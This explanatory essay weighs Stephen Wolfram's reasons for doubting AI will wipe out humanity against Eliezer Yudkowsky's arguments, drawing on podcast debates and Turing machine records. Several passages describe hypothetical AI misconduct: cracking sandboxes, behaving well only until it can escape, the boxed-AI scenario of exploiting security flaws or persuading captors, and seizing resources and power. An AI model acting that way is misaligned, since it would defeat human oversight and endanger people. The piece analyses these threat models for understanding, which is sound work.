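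## Why does Wolfram doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, and what is Yudkowsky's answer?

Wolfram thinks nobody can fully control a powerful AI, but he doesn't expect one to wipe out humanity. In the 2023 episode, Fridman brought up Yudkowsky when asking whether Wolfram worries about existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future). He later asked whether Wolfram is as concerned as Yudkowsky, and Wolfram said no, "perhaps that's because I'm intrinsically an optimist".

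Wolfram sounds more worried in the clip that opens the episode. He recalls that letting ChatGPT run code on his computer was a little scary, and he wonders how many constraints people should impose before putting AIs in charge of weapons. Fridman answers that an AI knows about sandboxes and has the tools to crack them. About two hours pass before Wolfram explains why he isn't more afraid.

### What Fridman left out

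Fridman described the fear as AI building smarter AI, which then builds still smarter AI. He also drew on Wolfram's picture of a "rulial space" of all possible rules, in which minds that think alike lie close together. Fridman said that a mind very far from ours in that space could still take the resources we need. Yudkowsky thinks so too. In his view, an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could have other uses for the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

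But this leaves out most of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking the danger is hard to avoid. He had given them on Fridman's podcast less than six weeks earlier, and he developed them with Nate Soares in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust an AI's weights until its outputs score well rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same scores. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, sums this up as AIs being "grown" rather than "crafted".

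The other missing point is how hard it is to get alignment (making an AI pursue what people intend) right at the first critical attempt. Yudkowsky told Fridman that scientists normally get decades to try a theory, see it fail and try another. If they fail to align an AI much smarter than they are, he said, everyone dies, so nobody gets to try again. On the podcast Modern Wisdom he contrasted this with early aviation, where a crash could injure the inventor but others could still build a better aircraft. Experiments on weaker AIs may not help enough, since an AI that can't yet escape has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are.

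How serious this is depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Current systems have already done things their developers didn't want, and the developers survived to study them. If capabilities grow gradually, there may be many more chances to learn from failures before one could be fatal. Yudkowsky replies that even the last of those chances would come from a system that couldn't have defeated humanity.

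He also doesn't expect an AI to spare people out of mild sympathy. *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* records his argument that getting an AI to care about people a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely. Ryan, one of the hosts, pointed out that humans mostly ignore other animals rather than killing them all, which is some comfort, but humans have also driven many species extinct without meaning to.

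### Is it like the argument for God?

Wolfram told Fridman that arguments for superintelligent doom remind him of the ontological argument for the existence of God. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks.) Anselm of Canterbury gave the classic version in the 1070s:

1. God is, by definition, a being than which nobody can conceive a greater.
2. Anyone who understands this definition has such a being in mind.
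3. A being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.
4. If God existed only in the mind, one could therefore conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. So God exists in reality.

A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Wolfram thinks people who argue that AI will wipe out humanity make a similar mistake. They start from a simple model in which there is always something greater, and forget that reality is more complicated.

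The comparison fits one part of the case fairly well. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". This works only if improvements don't get harder too quickly. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. But if every redesign adds at least 10 points, the growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. We can't determine which of these models is right by logic alone.

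However, Yudkowsky's argument for superintelligence rests on evidence about the world, while Anselm's argument rests on a definition. Yudkowsky points out that companies are trying to build superintelligence, and he sees no reason why human ability should be near the limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and have kept improving. This is evidence, though not proof, that the same will happen for all mental tasks.

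### Turing machines and the "apex intelligence"

Wolfram next argues that there is no apex intelligence, his term for the most intelligent thing that could exist. In the chapter "So Will It End Badly?" of his March 2023 essay, he considers whether AIs might improve themselves until one dominates everything else. He writes that computational irreducibility prevents this, because for any achievement, some other system always exceeds it. He concludes that there will be an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner.

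His example is how long a Turing machine can run before it stops. Take machines that read and write only 0s and 1s, on a tape that starts with 0 everywhere. One machine has two states, A and B:

- In state A, on a 0, it writes 1, moves right and switches to B.
- In state A, on a 1, it moves left and switches to B.
- In state B, on a 0, it writes 1, moves left and switches to A.
- In state B, on a 1, it stops.

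This machine writes four 1s and stops on its sixth step. No two-state machine that eventually stops runs longer. The records rise quickly with the number of states, and an online collaboration proved the five-state record in 2024.

| States | Possible machines | Most steps before stopping |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 2 | 20,736 | 6 |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | 21 |
| 4 | 25,600,000,000 | 107 |
| 5 | about 63 trillion | 47,176,870 |

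Wolfram is right that there is no overall record, but the reason has little to do with irreducibility. A machine with a million states can move a million cells to the right, changing state at each step, and then stop. Adding more states allows a longer run. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no program can calculate the record for every size of machine. If one could, we could tell whether any machine ever stops by running it for the record number of steps for its size.

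Each row of the table does have a winner. Earth has a limited supply of chips and electricity at any given time, so its AIs are more like the machines in one row than like all possible machines. Fridman made essentially this point when he said the question is who is the most intelligent on Earth now. A chess program can beat every human without being the best possible player. Similarly, an AI could be dangerous if it were sufficiently more intelligent than us.

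The table also supports Wolfram by showing that the best machine depends on what is measured. The three-state machine that runs longest, for 21 steps, leaves five 1s on the tape, while another stops sooner and leaves six. So perhaps no AI will be the best at everything. But humans came to dominate other animals without being the strongest or the fastest.

An ecosystem wouldn't necessarily protect people either. Rival AIs might keep one another in check and still use up what humans need, as competing companies can overfish the same sea. Even if "there is always a better system", one dominant AI could replace another with no period of balance between them.

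Wolfram concedes some of this in the essay. He writes that an ecosystem may emerge eventually but not in the shorter term, and that concentrating AI in a few systems carries "a certain danger". He also worries that AIs could inherit from humans a "drive to win", perhaps even against humans, and hopes that his proposed AI constitution would override it. He left these substantial reservations out of most of his answers to Fridman. Wolfram kept the chapter title in the 2026 ebook.

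### Unexpected corners

Wolfram also told Fridman that catastrophes rarely go as simply as people imagine. Someone might release a biological weapon expecting it to kill everyone, but people differ, and the weapon may not work quite as planned. An asteroid might cool the Earth for a couple of years and kill many things, but not everything. Irreducibility means there are always "unexpected corners". He allowed for exceptions, such as a black hole swallowing the planet.

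The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago offers little reassurance. Life survived, but about three quarters of plant and animal species died out, including all the dinosaurs except birds, and human extinction requires the loss of only one species. Humans have better chances than the dinosaurs had because they live on every continent and can store food, but these advantages don't follow from irreducibility.

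An asteroid also doesn't go after survivors, whereas an AI that wanted people out of the way could search for them. Yudkowsky instead uses the asteroid to criticize the phrase "AI risk". According to MIRI (2025), the research institute he co-founded, he objects that nobody would talk about "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

Wolfram's argument is more effective against that degree of confidence. If a prediction of doom depended on five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, its probability would be 33 per cent. Yudkowsky answers that many different paths lead to the same end. In a 2023 TED talk, he said he couldn't predict how a conflict with a smarter AI would go, for the same reason that he couldn't predict exactly how someone would lose to a top chess program. He can predict that the program will win, but if he could also predict its moves, he would play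 as well as it does.

In Wolfram's own terms, the winner of a chess game is a pocket of reducibility, like the pressure of a gas whose molecules nobody can follow. So irreducibility alone can't refute Yudkowsky. But the chess analogy doesn't show that the outcome of a conflict with AI is equally easy to predict. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas people currently control the power stations, factories and weapons. A weak player can beat a very strong one who starts with few enough pieces.

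Yudkowsky tried to weaken this objection in his episode with Fridman. He asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a box connected to the internet of an alien civilisation that thinks far more slowly than him. Fridman could look for security flaws or persuade an alien to help, and the aliens would hardly have time to react. This is a plausible way to overcome a bad start, but it depends on how well the aliens have secured their computers and how much they have already connected to them.

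If we can't predict what AI will do, we can't be confident that it will be safe or that it will wipe us out. To conclude that we'll probably be fine, Wolfram needs a reason to think that most of the possible outcomes include people. His reason in the essay is a feeling that nature is in "some kind of 'equilibrium'", but he immediately adds that AIs are new and may be different. Yudkowsky thinks few outcomes include people, because very few of the goals an AI might have would require living humans.

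### Four hours with Yudkowsky

Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed AI risk in November 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in an episode titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. According to the episode's description, Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the kind of goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

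Much of the disagreement was about what a goal is. Wolfram asked what it means for a machine to want something, and he and Yudkowsky discussed whether water "wants" to fall. We can answer Wolfram's question without settling what goes on inside the machine. If a system keeps finding ways around obstacles to the same result, assuming that it has a goal helps us predict what it will do. Water stops in the first hollow it reaches, while a person heading for the sea will climb out and keep going. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a post by a listener who expects AI to kill everyone, proposes a similar test, which is to look at where a system steers the world and ask whether people would like it there.

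They also disagreed about what irreducibility and physics have to do with the danger. Wolfram argued that an AI might have a valid conception of physics completely alien to ours. The listener accepted this but replied that we can still use our own to ask whether the AI will kill us. A commenter on the post complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument didn't seem to depend on it.

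Accounts of the conversation differ on how Wolfram views the value of human survival. *AI #90: The Wall* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces live notes by a listener called Tenobrus, who reported Wolfram saying that caring about humanity seems almost spiritual and unscientific. Mowshowitz, who skipped the podcast, wondered from such notes whether Wolfram thought human extinction was good. The other listener's post describes a milder exchange, in which Yudkowsky would say that AI will do bad things and Wolfram would ask what "bad" really is. Neither account establishes that Wolfram would welcome extinction.

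They came closer to agreeing when Wolfram turned to how machine learning works. He suggested that small accidental quirks in a trained system could cause unwanted behaviour later, which is close to Yudkowsky's concern. Tenobrus also quoted Wolfram as saying that if people just let computation run, "most of those things will be things humans do not care about". By the end, according to the listener's post, Wolfram was willing to suppose that an AI would have at least one goal nobody intended, and the question was whether an arbitrary goal is usually lethal.

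Wolfram's intuition was that AI won't wipe out humanity, and he compared the range of possible AI goals to that of mollusc shells. He had argued in *A New Kind of Science* that nearly every shell shape a simple growth rule can produce occurs somewhere in nature, and that each has a place there. But a shell's shape doesn't make a mollusc gather ever more resources. Yudkowsky thinks most goals would make a capable AI do so, because resources and continued existence help with almost anything. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

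The listener who wrote the post agrees with Yudkowsky but admits to not understanding why almost every goal would make an AI "go hard enough" to be lethal. A commenter argued that an AI with a project lasting decades would have to worry about nuclear war, and that reliably preventing one would take about as much power as ruling the world. The listener objected that disabling the weapons would be easier, and the commenter replied that governments could rebuild them. This reasoning applies to an AI that insists on near-certain success, but one that accepts a good chance has much less reason to take over, and the example doesn't show which kind developers will produce.

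Wolfram ended by asking Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations, since they didn't share intuitions. The listener found this exasperating after they had spent hours discussing those intuitions. The request was still fair, because neither man had a way to measure what share of possible goals is lethal.

Other listeners were divided. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) calls the conversation long and rambling but better than expected, and finds that the two understood each other by the fourth hour. Mowshowitz quotes one reaction that Yudkowsky was "obviously right" and Wolfram was hiding in philosophy. A commenter defended Wolfram, saying he was picking the argument apart to learn it, even where he felt like agreeing. Another replied that Wolfram should have prepared by at least skimming the outlines of Yudkowsky's key writings. Yudkowsky called it a fine conversation,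 but said he would also like one with a scientist who takes for granted that everyone's possible death is a big deal.

### Bigger minds and successors

Six months later, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram says there would be little to discuss if the subject were computation in general, because by his principle of computational equivalence even quite simple systems already reach the top level of sophistication. But brains have the more specific job of turning a large amount of sensory input into a few decisions, which they do by exploiting pockets of reducibility instead of simulating every detail. A bigger brain might hold more of these pockets in mind at once and so model the world more precisely. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and a larger mind might use millions.

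Wolfram concedes more to Yudkowsky here than in the apex argument. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it, and a mind with more shortcuts can predict more and plan better. Wolfram still holds that no brain can overcome irreducibility. A bigger mind's advantage therefore depends on how many useful shortcuts people have missed. AI's recent results in mathematics and physics suggest that people have missed many, at least in those fields.

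Wolfram also continues to use "intelligence" in a much broader sense. In a livestream, *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said that a neural network with random weights does computation as sophisticated as a trained one does, but humans can't make sense of it, and that in this sense alien intelligence is "all over the place". This may well be true, but a network with random weights doesn't steer anything towards a result, so living safely among such systems is little evidence that we could live safely with an AI that does.

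In February 2026 Daniel Faggella interviewed Wolfram for a series on whether AI could be a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to the description of The Trajectory's *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a “Successor” Exist?* (2026), Wolfram argued that goodness, suffering and moral progress may not extend beyond the present human context. But people don't need a cosmic standard of goodness to prefer survival. Wolfram himself thinks humans have to choose what AI is for, and they can choose survival. If he is right that goodness is a human matter, an AI that replaced us couldn't carry it on, which makes extinction look worse.
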